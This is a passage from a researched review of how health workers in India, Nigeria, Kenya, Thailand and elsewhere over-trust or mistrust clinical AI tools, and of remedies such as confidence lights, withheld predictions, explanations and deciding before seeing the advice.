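India has nearly a million community health workers called ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists), who start work after three to four weeks of training. Their supervisors are auxiliary nurse-midwives, who each have 18 months of training and cover several villages. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2024) gave 20 ASHAs in Rajasthan a WhatsApp chatbot for two months. It used GPT-4 and drew its answers from government guidelines and training handbooks. When it had no answer, it sent the question to nurse-midwives and waited for at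 least three of them to agree.

The chatbot could not answer 264 of the ASHAs' 1,612 clinical questions, and the nurse-midwives who served as backup agreed on an answer to only 19 of those, after an average of almost 59 hours. Many of the nurse-midwives felt overworked, and some were afraid to reveal what they did not know. The ASHAs also had reason to prefer the chatbot, because senior staff had scolded them for not knowing basic facts.

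At first the ASHAs tested the chatbot with questions they could already answer. When unsure, they compared its replies with a handbook or asked a nurse-midwife or doctor. The replies kept being right, so the ASHAs checked them less and less. One ASHA consulted the chatbot in the home of an anaemic pregnant woman and immediately passed on its dietary advice.

This is a sensible way to build trust, but the questions an ASHA can already answer are probably the easier ones, so a tool could pass her test and still be unreliable on the hard ones. If she then stops checking, she is unlikely to notice its errors. In a pilot, field workers judged nine of the chatbot's 299 answers (3%) inaccurate. At that rate, about 40 of the answers ASHAs received during the two months would have been wrong, although the researchers had fixed some of the problems by then.

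Limited knowledge of AI may also push health workers towards trust. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a study of AI training for ASHAs, cites earlier research in which ASHAs often treated AI output as infallible. It also describes an experiment from *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), in which ASHAs used WhatsApp chatbots that differed only in how they framed their advice. The ASHAs preferred advice told as a story to plain information, but in ambiguous cases the stories led them to rely on the advice uncritically.

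A study in Lagos also suggests this. Moosa Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, asked 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health workers to answer patients' questions with and without ChatGPT. In a survey afterwards, reported in the study's 2025 preprint, the doctors and nurses were more likely than the community health workers to disagree with ChatGPT, and put more trust in their usual sources. However, the survey measured opinions, not what participants do with wrong advice. The community health workers may also have disagreed less because they had more to learn from ChatGPT.

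The effect of a missing diagnostic test is harder to establish. To measure it, researchers would have to show clinicians the same AI advice with and without a test result.

### Tools that cost time and money

Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, is a well-known example of a tool that had problems in the field. Google tested it in Thailand, which had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read the images, while the software could in principle read them in ten minutes.

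Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the software. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images as unreadable. Nurses had to send each patient whose image was rejected to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which frustrated them when they could see no sign of disease in the picture. Slow internet connections also delayed the results. One nurse said her clinic could screen only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

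NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* describes how some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because a referral would take time, money and travel. A nurse could make this choice even if she believed every reading the software gave, so it does not necessarily show distrust. Making referrals less burdensome might have changed her mind where better accuracy would not. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that Google's team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the unreadable images first and patients travelled only if they needed to.

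The nurses had not been hostile to the software. Several told Beede and colleagues that doctors dismissed their readings ("They don't believe us") and hoped the software would back them up. But if doctors believe a nurse only when the software agrees, the nurse has a reason to go along with it.

The software was accurate. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. It detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same images, and the two raised false alarms about equally often. In India, Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, examined a sample of images after the software had screened 600,000 people. It detected 97% of the most severe cases,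 but 13% of the patients in the sample had no gradable photograph. Google says the companies bringing the software to Indian and Thai clinics aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years.

Extra work can also keep clinicians from using a tool they approve of. Kamau, Mbugua and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility, acceptance, and workflow integration of an AI-enabled clinical decision support system*, studied an LLM-based tool for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes at ten facilities in Kiambu County, Kenya. Across 300 reviews, expert physicians agreed fully with the tool's recommendations in 67%, agreed partly in 26%, and disagreed in 7%. The main obstacle reported in interviews was that busy staff had to enter the same information twice, on paper and on a computer. Kamau and colleagues conclude that the barrier was this extra work, not reluctance towards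 AI.

Only 29 clinicians answered the survey and 11 people gave interviews, so other obstacles may be common elsewhere. The 93% rate of full or partial agreement measures the quality of the advice, not how clinicians responded to it while treating patients.

Most of the experts' disagreements concerned medicines and treatment plans, where local supplies and guidelines matter most. A clinician has to reject advice to prescribe a drug that the pharmacy doesn't stock, and Penda's staff also complained about such advice. It is less clear whether bad treatment advice makes clinicians doubt the tool's diagnoses. Using local guidelines should help, as it may have in Rajasthan, but it does not remove every error. Three of the nine inaccurate answers in the chatbot's pilot came from inconsistencies in documents approved by the Indian government.

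Some developers are trying to avoid relying on the internet. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) announced a trial of a free telephone line that lets health workers without a computer, smartphone or internet connection ask an LLM questions.

### Health workers who followed a third of the advice

Clinicians can also accept some advice and reject other advice with little relation to whether it is right. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma, at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each of 660 patients, a health worker wrote a care plan, read an LLM's comments on it and could then revise it. A physician examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment. The physician later compared the health worker's first and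 final plans without knowing which was which.

The workers revised their plans before any test results came back, so they had to judge the advice by talking to and examining the patient, much as they would in a clinic with no laboratory.

The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said that the LLM had helped them provide better care for 95%. But the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The LLM reduced the share of plans with a missing medicine from about 38% to 36%, but it also led workers to order more tests that the physicians thought useless.

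The LLM made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the workers followed about a third of them. Recommendations about tests or prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it, and the workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that moved it closer. Following the advice therefore changed many plans but produced almost no average improvement.

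The results for laboratory tests were similar. After reading the LLM's comments, workers ordered anaemia tests for 14.5% of the patients in that analysis, up from 9.1%. But the share who had anaemia and went untested fell only from 10.0% to 9.8%, so almost all the extra tests went to people without anaemia. The LLM had a more sensible effect on malaria testing, cutting the rate from 54% to 50% in a group where fewer than 3% had the disease.

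The researchers had trained the workers to treat the advice as potentially flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with, but this evidently did not teach them to tell which parts were flawed. The workers might have chosen more carefully if patients' treatment had depended on their plans. The physicians were also an imperfect standard, since they failed to order tests for about as many of the anaemic patients as the workers did.

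### How accepted errors disappear

When a clinician accepts a wrong suggestion from an AI tool, it becomes the diagnosis in the patient's record. If the clinic later checks the tool against its records, the wrong suggestion counts as correct.

Suppose a tool makes correct suggestions for 850 of 1,000 patients, and clinicians accept all 850. Its apparent accuracy then depends on how many of the 150 wrong suggestions they also accept.

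| Wrong suggestions accepted | Records that match the tool | Apparent accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 150 | 880 | 88% | 85% |
| 90 of 150 | 940 | 94% | 85% |
| 150 of 150 | 1,000 | 100% | 85% |

In this kind of audit, the tool's "accuracy" is the rate at which clinicians accept its advice, so the tool appears most accurate where they check it least. Retraining the tool on these records could also teach it the errors that clinicians accepted, as in the earlier malaria example, though this is an inference and not a field observation.

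An LLM can also reinforce a clinician's error within a single visit, because it reviews only what the clinician wrote down. If a health worker forgets to ask about a symptom, the LLM may agree with the resulting diagnosis, and the worker may take this as a second opinion. In Kano, the LLM's feedback improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms that the physician had noted. But this closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians', so incomplete notes were not the main problem.

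Health workers may not report even the errors they notice, so a manager who relies on error reports could think a tool is more accurate than it is. The workers in Kano reported an LLM error in only 0.5% of visits, or about three in total. Yet when they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered the question agreed that the LLM's feedback had contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues think that having to explain each error in writing may have discouraged reporting.

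Expert reviews of the files can be misleading too. Academic physicians reviewed 59 of the Kano patients. The researchers had selected these patients because the treating physician had seen serious harm in the original plan or a large change after the LLM's feedback. The reviewers thought the feedback had cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the treating physicians saw a drop of only 4 points, which could have been chance.

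Much of this disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more care. The academic physicians may have understood the long-term risks better. Or the treating physicians, having met the patients, may have doubted that they would keep up with more intensive treatment. Nobody knows which group was right, but a health system with only the academic physicians' opinions would have reported a clear success. The Penda studies should therefore be read with some caution, because their reviewers also judged care from written notes.

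### When an error comes to light

Noticing an error can make clinicians trust a tool's correct advice less. The Rajasthan study recorded a mild version of this. When the chatbot could not answer a spoken question, it showed the ASHA a transcript, and some ASHAs saw that it had misheard them. A few stopped asking critical questions by voice, and one asked her nurse-midwife, rather than the chatbot, which vaccine to give.

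Her distrust was well placed, because the chatbot did make mistakes with speech and she could ask someone else. Clinicians may often be less accurate about where a tool is weak. A misheard word or an unfamiliar drug name is easy to spot, but a wrong diagnosis can look correct. Clinicians could therefore lose trust in a tool because of mistakes that do little harm, yet still trust it when it makes very harmful ones.

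Automation bias could eventually lead to distrust. When clinicians accept a tool's errors without noticing, the tool seems better than it is, and they check it less. If a child they treated on its advice then dies, they may stop using it altogether, even for the diseases it diagnoses well. This sequence is plausible but speculative, since confirming it would take years of observation in the same clinics.

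### Patients who never come back

Clinicians can correct either mistake only if they find out what happened to the patient. Without follow-up they don't find out, because a child who recovers from an illness that the tool misdiagnosed doesn't come back, and a child who gets worse may go to a different clinic. Even clinicians who learn the outcome may draw the wrong lesson from it, as physicians did in the laboratory.

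In Rwanda, referrals to health facilities fell by about 24% after community health workers began using a digital tool that guided them through symptom checks and decisions about whether to treat or refer each patient. CHW Central (2026), a website about community health work, attributes the fall to health workers safely treating many patients in the community, but the result is hard to interpret without follow-up.

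Suppose the workers used to refer 100 patients and now refer 76. The fall in referrals would be the same whether the other 24 all had minor illnesses, and the tool saved them a journey, or two of them had meningitis. The evaluation, *Implementation and evaluation of a community health workers led digital integrated diseases* (2026), calls for close follow-up to detect patients whose condition worsens.

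Chatbot advice can also lead health workers to skip the follow-up that would have shown the advice was wrong. One ASHA in Rajasthan mixed up the vaccines for two babies at a crowded session. She asked the chatbot, which told her that she could give the missed vaccine the next month. She said that without this reassurance she would have visited the babies' homes repeatedly to make sure they were well. The advice may have been right, but if it was wrong, she skipped the visits most likely to reveal the harm, and her supervisor might never have found out.

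Rwanda may provide better evidence on LLMs. Rutunda and colleagues found that LLMs outscored Rwandan clinicians on written questions, but they warn that health workers might not follow the LLMs' advice in practice, which could cancel the benefit to patients. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* is a published protocol for an observational study of LLMs as an aid to Rwandan community health workers.

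### Do clinicians lose skills when they use a tool?

A clinician who relies on a tool for long enough might become worse at the task without it. This is called deskilling, and it would make automation bias harder to correct because the clinician would be less able to recognise when the tool is wrong.

The most-discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared the adenoma detection rate over about three months before the AI was introduced with the rate over three months after. This rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a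 growth that can become cancerous.

| | Before the AI arrived | Afterwards, with the AI off | Afterwards, with the AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69). Omer Ahmad of University College London called this "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" in Healthcare in Europe.

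But the study was observational, and other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The new patients may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. Busier endoscopists may also have worked faster, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking.

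The last column of the table adds to this doubt. Even with the AI on, endoscopists found adenomas less often than before it was introduced, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Deskilling could explain this if the endoscopists lost more skill than the AI made up for. A change in patients or workload would explain it at least as easily, because it would lower the rate whether the AI was on or off. The rate also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which might be a return to normal after a few unusually good months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

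Researchers who published replies disagreed about what the result would mean if it were real. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred the term "skill reallocation". They argued that endoscopists who have AI may spend less effort searching each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining, and that this shift is unsafe only if they can no longer manage when the AI is absent or wrong. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov were more worried. Their letter cited an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes moved less with AI, and they suggested that users wait for the AI's markings instead of searching. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their work was "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

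A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no deskilling. It followed endoscopists for three years at one centre where half of the endoscopy units had AI, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. In examinations without AI, endoscopists who had started with an adenoma detection rate of at least 25% improved, while the others neither improved nor got worse.

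This is reassuring, but *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that the research team included developers of the AI. The better endoscopists might also have improved through ordinary practice. Together, the two studies leave deskilling plausible but unproven, even for this one task.

If deskilling occurs, clinics with unreliable power or internet would suffer from it sooner, because their tools can stop working during the working day. The same interruptions would also force staff to keep practising without the tools. Many health workers also have less skill to lose. In Kano, nearly two-thirds of the unaided plans contained an error.

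### Do staff who learn with a tool learn to catch its errors?

For new staff, the greater risk may be that they never develop the skill. Neither colonoscopy study can show whether this happens, because each of the Polish endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and Okumura and colleagues excluded examinations by novices. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues agree that evidence on less experienced endoscopists is scarce.

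Some evidence suggests that health workers learn from these tools. Korom and colleagues reported that clinicians at Penda triggered fewer red alerts at the first check as the study went on. In Rajasthan, 59% of the ASHAs' questions were follow-ups suggested by the chatbot, and these introduced them to medical terms they had not known. One ASHA said she could now answer questions at her monthly training sessions. The Thai nurses hoped that using the software would make them better at reading eye images. Apart from Penda's alerts, these are workers' own reports and hopes, not measurements of skill.

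Clinicians can also learn from a tool without learning to catch its errors. Suppose a tool diagnoses most children well but often mistakes pneumonia for malaria in malnourished infants. A new clinical officer who learns from it will get better at treating most children but will also learn the mistake. When the tool next makes this mistake, the officer will believe the diagnosis, however carefully they check it. To learn that the tool is wrong, they need other information, such as a test result, a senior colleague's opinion or news of what happened to the infant.

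More skilled clinicians may learn more from using AI. In Okumura and colleagues' colonoscopy study, both the stronger and the weaker endoscopists improved in examinations with the AI, but only the stronger ones also improved in examinations without it. If primary care is similar, the least-trained staff would gain the least lasting skill from a tool while depending on it the most.

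## What helps clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice?

Some remedies help clinicians tell good advice from bad. Others, such as a general warning to be careful, only raise or lower clinicians' trust in a tool, regardless of whether its advice is good.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more selective kind of warning on 72 Pakistani physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All of the physicians had already had training in using LLMs. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate and clinically significant errors. A randomly chosen control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw a "nudge" with two parts:

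- a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes
- a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light.

The rating was the average confidence of three LLMs from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. According to the registration that Lahore University of Management Sciences filed under the same title, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's stated accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

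Reviewers graded the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had seen the nudge. The nudged group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is a useful gain from a simple change to the screen, but the average alone does not show whether the physicians' judgement improved. Half of the recommendations were flawed, so physicians could have done better just by being more suspicious of all the advice. The table shows two hypothetical patterns that would each produce the 7.6-point gain. The last column applies each pattern to a clinic where 8% of the advice is flawed, close to the share of harmful replies that reviewers found in the first version of Penda's tool.

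| | Change on flawed advice | Change on sound advice | Average in the trial | Average in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better judgement | +15.2 points | 0 | +7.6 points | +1.2 points |
| General wariness | +20.2 points | −5.0 points | +7.6 points | −3.0 points |

The coloured light could improve judgement because it changes from case to case. The accuracy statement is the same for every case, so on its own it can only raise or lower trust in the tool overall. It could also lead clinicians to trust the tool too much, because a tool that scores 90% on standard datasets might be right much less often in a rural clinic. The trial tested the light and the statement together, so we don't know how much each contributed.

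### Would three models notice a gap that they share?

The traffic light works only if the rating models detect bad advice. This was easier in the trial than it would be in a clinic, because people had planted the errors. GPT-5.1 had written the original advice and was also one of the models rating it, so in ordinary use it would have to detect its own mistakes.

Models from different companies are less independent than they seem, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 LLMs to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they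 came from different companies. When one model marked another's answers, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct.

The nearest evidence on local knowledge comes from law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

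The Pakistani rule is better than a vote in this respect because one doubtful model can change the colour. If ChatGPT's stated accuracy were 90% and the three ratings were 100%, 100% and 60%, the average would be about 87% and the light would be red. But this only works if at least one model doesn't share the knowledge gap. One of the three might well correctly identify a Kenyan brand of cough syrup that the others misclassify as an antibiotic. It seems less likely that any of them would flag "abnormal" as the wrong label for an oxygen saturation of 95% in Nairobi, if all three were trained on normal values from medical writing about people at sea level. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the general point that when every model shares a consistent error, there is no disagreement to detect.

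All three models also use the same notes. If the clinician has not counted a feverish child's breaths, all three may rate pneumonia as unlikely, and the traffic light could show green for a prescription of malaria tablets. The light should therefore catch mistakes that only one model makes, but a health system with little local data can't count on it to catch errors caused by that lack of data. A green light might even make such an error more convincing.

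### When the tool withholds its prediction

Software can also hide the predictions most likely to be wrong and leave those decisions to the clinician, an approach called selective prediction. Developers usually test this in simulations that assume a clinician who sees no prediction will decide exactly as they would without the tool. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine American states.

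Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of these conditions, or none. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw an AI's score for every condition. The remaining 134 saw scores only where these were likely to help, and otherwise saw the message "the model defers to you".

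The researchers knew the right diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction. They also hid some right predictions, which made up about 11% of all hidden predictions, because real software would make such mistakes. The table covers the conditions for which the software classified its prediction as potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Misleading predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
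| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions returned unneeded treatment almost to its level without AI. It did not reduce missed treatment, which stayed 11 points above its level without AI. Overall accuracy recovered only partly, although the remaining 7-point gap was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may be the worse error in these patients.

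Clinicians most likely took the missing score as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". People learn from smoke alarms and drug warnings that no alert means no problem, and ticking one box does little to counter that habit. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness, and may not consider pneumonia.

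When the AI withheld its prediction, the rate of missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, compared with 2 points among those who had. Experience with such tools might teach clinicians what a withheld prediction means. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate these explanations.

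Selective prediction would probably do worse in a clinic with little local data. Real software has no access to the correct diagnosis, so it must use its own uncertainty to select which predictions to hide. A tool trained on few malnourished infants can give a wrong prediction with high confidence, and would then display it. When the tool does withhold a prediction, a message that names the next step, such as "pneumonia not assessed: count the breaths", might be harder to mistake for an all-clear, though the experiment didn't test that wording.

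### Why explanations can mislead

Explanations might help clinicians judge advice. The heatmaps in the JAMA study of biased tools barely helped, but written reasons might do more. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested written reasons on 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. In each of 15 scenarios, the students divided 100 percentage points among five medicines according to how likely each was to be the right choice. They then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, with or without an explanation, and could divide the points again. The AI was right about 73% of the time.

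The size of the change shows how reliable a student thought the advice was. A student with no idea of the answer would start by giving each medicine a 20% chance of being correct, and should then raise the one the AI recommended to 73%, which is the AI's accuracy. A student who raises it to 88% is treating the AI as 88% accurate.

Students who read explanations gave the AI's correct advice as much weight as if the AI were 88.2% accurate, and its wrong advice as much weight as if it were 79.2% accurate. They could therefore tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but they still gave wrong advice more weight than the AI's average accuracy justified. Explanations accounted for only about 4 points of this trust, so the students would have trusted the AI too much even without them.

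Adding an explanation to the AI's recommendation raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. An LLM writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, so how well an answer is argued is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Human advisers often hesitate or hedge when they are unsure, and people are used to reading those signs. Showing probabilities ("70% B, 30% A") did not help. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points if it gave probabilities and by 3.1 points if it named a single medicine.

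Because the AI was usually right, explanations still raised average accuracy by about 3.3 points. On these figures, they would lower accuracy overall only for patients on whom the AI was right less than about 44% of the time. But explanations slightly lowered overall accuracy among the more capable students who were suitably unsure of themselves, the people a clinic would most want to catch the AI's errors. For these students, explanations raised accuracy by 3.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 12.4 points when it was wrong.

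Explanations helped radiologists more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no LLM, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. They followed more than 90% of the correct diagnoses and about 30% of the wrong ones. Radiologists who saw diagnoses without the reasoning followed a similar share of the wrong ones.

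Some of the gain may have come from better advice rather than better judgement, because the LLM was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%). When the researchers kept only the cases in which every format was equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

The radiologists also had an average of nearly 14 years' experience and the scan in front of them, so they could compare each step with the image. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 Korean study of chest imaging in which good rationales led readers to accept more correct advice but could also make them rely on wrong advice. Expertise protected them more than confidence did. An explanation is probably most useful when it points to something the clinician can check. For example, a clinical officer can recount a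 breathing rate that the explanation describes as fast, but can only agree or disagree that the symptoms are typical of malaria.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A clinician who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the tool's advice cannot anchor on that advice. Xu and colleagues recommend this order because some physicians in their experiment deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first, although the order made little difference to final accuracy. Columbia DBMI calls this deference the weak point in the protection that expertise gives.

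In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared using AI before and after physicians made their own assessment. They gave 70 American physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs. The results slightly favoured seeing the AI first.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
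| Physician decides first, then sees the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physician sees the AI's analysis first | 85% |

The 3-point difference between seeing the AI's advice first and deciding first could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, however, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Among those who decided first, the advice improved these parts of the answer in 52 cases and worsened them in 12. The AI alone scored 87%, so physicians in the trial had few chances to reject bad advice, which is where deciding first should help most.

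Deciding first also weakened the AI's advice. Physicians in that group pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI was supposed to do its own analysis, but in 48% of a sample of these cases its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A physician who had missed the diagnosis could therefore see their own mistake repeated as a second opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that such input can make the AI's advice better or worse. To avoid this influence, the software should send the model the patient's symptoms and results, and withhold the clinician's diagnosis until the model has answered.

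A stronger objection to making clinicians always decide first is that someone who has settled on malaria may never ask the questions that would point to pneumonia. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014), a randomised trial with computer-simulated patients, found that family doctors were more accurate when they got a list of possible diagnoses early. The radiology study cites research in which suggestions made little difference once doctors had formed a first hypothesis. Early suggestions may correct more errors, while late ones may mislead clinicians less often. If so, the better order depends on how often the tool is wrong. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that accuracy rose substantially with either order.

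One variation shows advice only when it contradicts the person's own answer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this on a non-medical task, deciding whether faces matched. Participants changed their answer 59% of the time when right advice contradicted a wrong answer, and 16% of the time when wrong advice contradicted a right one. The ratio of these rates, about 3.7, is better than in eight of the nine clinical studies compared earlier. At these rates, the poorly represented patients in the earlier worked example would see a gain of about 2.3 points instead of a loss.

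The participants were comparing faces, and clinicians may behave differently. Overall accuracy was no better than when participants saw the advice every time. The design also gives no protection when the person and the tool make the same mistake, because no message appears. This happened in about a quarter of the cases with wrong advice.

Patients may also prefer that doctors assess them before looking at AI output. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's dislike of diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor in the story did this. Some said this order was a safeguard against wrong AI output.

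### Making clinicians justify an override

Many record systems ask clinicians for a reason when they dismiss an alert, which makes rejecting advice slower than accepting it, whether or not the advice is right. In the annotation experiment described earlier, people corrected fewer AI errors when correcting them took more effort, so asking for a reason probably leads clinicians to accept more advice, both good and bad. This would help if the tool were very accurate and clinicians were rejecting its good advice, but with a biased tool, clinicians would more often switch from a right decision to a wrong one for the patients the tool serves worst.

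The reasons themselves may not reveal much, since most of those in the blood-pressure study amounted to "later".

It would be fairer to ask clinicians for a reason whenever they change their first answer, as well as when they reject advice. Accepting and rejecting would then take the same effort, and a clinician about to abandon a correct diagnosis would have to explain why. Xu and colleagues suggest bringing in a second person when the AI's advice greatly alters the first assessment. Both ideas are plausible, but neither is supported by evidence comparable to the trials above. The second also requires an available colleague, which was already a problem for the chatbot in Rajasthan.

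### Training

Training is the most popular remedy, but its results against wrong advice have been disappointing. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that physicians in the first Pakistani trial still scored lower with flawed advice after a 20-hour course. The trained workers in Kano were also still poor at choosing which advice to follow.

Training may do more to help clinicians benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that LLM support helps clinicians more when they have had AI-literacy training. Clinicians at Penda also acted on more of the tool's alerts with coaching, though technical repairs made around the same time may have contributed.

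This difference is not surprising, because learning how to use the tool and why LLMs make mistakes doesn't help a clinician judge whether a particular child has pneumonia. Teaching clinicians a tool's specific weaknesses, for example that it misses tuberculosis in patients with advanced HIV, should be more useful because they would know when to be suspicious, but someone has to discover those weaknesses first.

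The nudge trial's registration required every participant to have had at least 10 hours of LLM training, so the 7.6-point gain came on top of any benefit from that training. The comparison is rough, but a warning at the moment of decision may help clinicians more than further training.

### What would each remedy cost a crowded clinic?

Physicians in the nudge trial had about 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, with no patient to examine. A clinical officer at Penda sees five or six patients an hour, which leaves 10 to 12 minutes for the whole visit. The table estimates how much time each remedy would take for a clinician who sees 40 patients a day and uses the tool for every one.

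| Remedy | What it uses up | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | Three more LLM requests per recommendation | Seconds of waiting, and a working internet connection |
| Withheld predictions | The clinician's own effort, and sometimes a test | No extra connection, but harder decisions |
| Step-by-step explanation | Reading about 126 extra words | About 20 minutes a day |
| Deciding first | 57 to 92 seconds per case in Everett and colleagues' trial | About 40 to 60 minutes a day |
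| Written reason for overrides | Typing, at an assumed 20 seconds each | About 7 minutes a day for 20 overrides |
| Training | 10 to 20 hours per clinician | The time for 50 to 120 visits, and again for each new recruit |

The reading time assumes 240 words a minute and compares the step-by-step explanations in the radiology study with its shortest format. The figure for deciding first is probably too high for a clinic. Everett and colleagues' physicians wrote out findings for and against each diagnosis, and the 57-second difference was not statistically significant. (It rose to 92 seconds once the researchers left out six people who had not followed the instructions.)

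Clinicians who already type diagnoses into an electronic record could reach their own diagnosis before seeing any advice, with almost no extra work, if the software waited for that entry. The second version of Penda's tool worked roughly this way. Where staff write on paper and copy their notes into a computer later, the advice would arrive after the patient had left.

The burden of withholding predictions is the hardest to measure in minutes. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld its prediction than when they had no AI, and they had X-rays and laboratory results for every patient. A clinical officer without those tests might have to refer the patient, which takes little of the clinic's time but can require a day's travel for the family.

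## How can a health system with little data check a tool, and who must do it?

A clinic can warn its staff about a tool's weaknesses only if somebody has looked for them. Even a small health system can do much of this work before clinicians see any of the tool's advice, in roughly this order:

1. Run the tool in shadow mode, which means on real cases with its output hidden from clinicians.
2. Have local clinicians judge a sample of the output.
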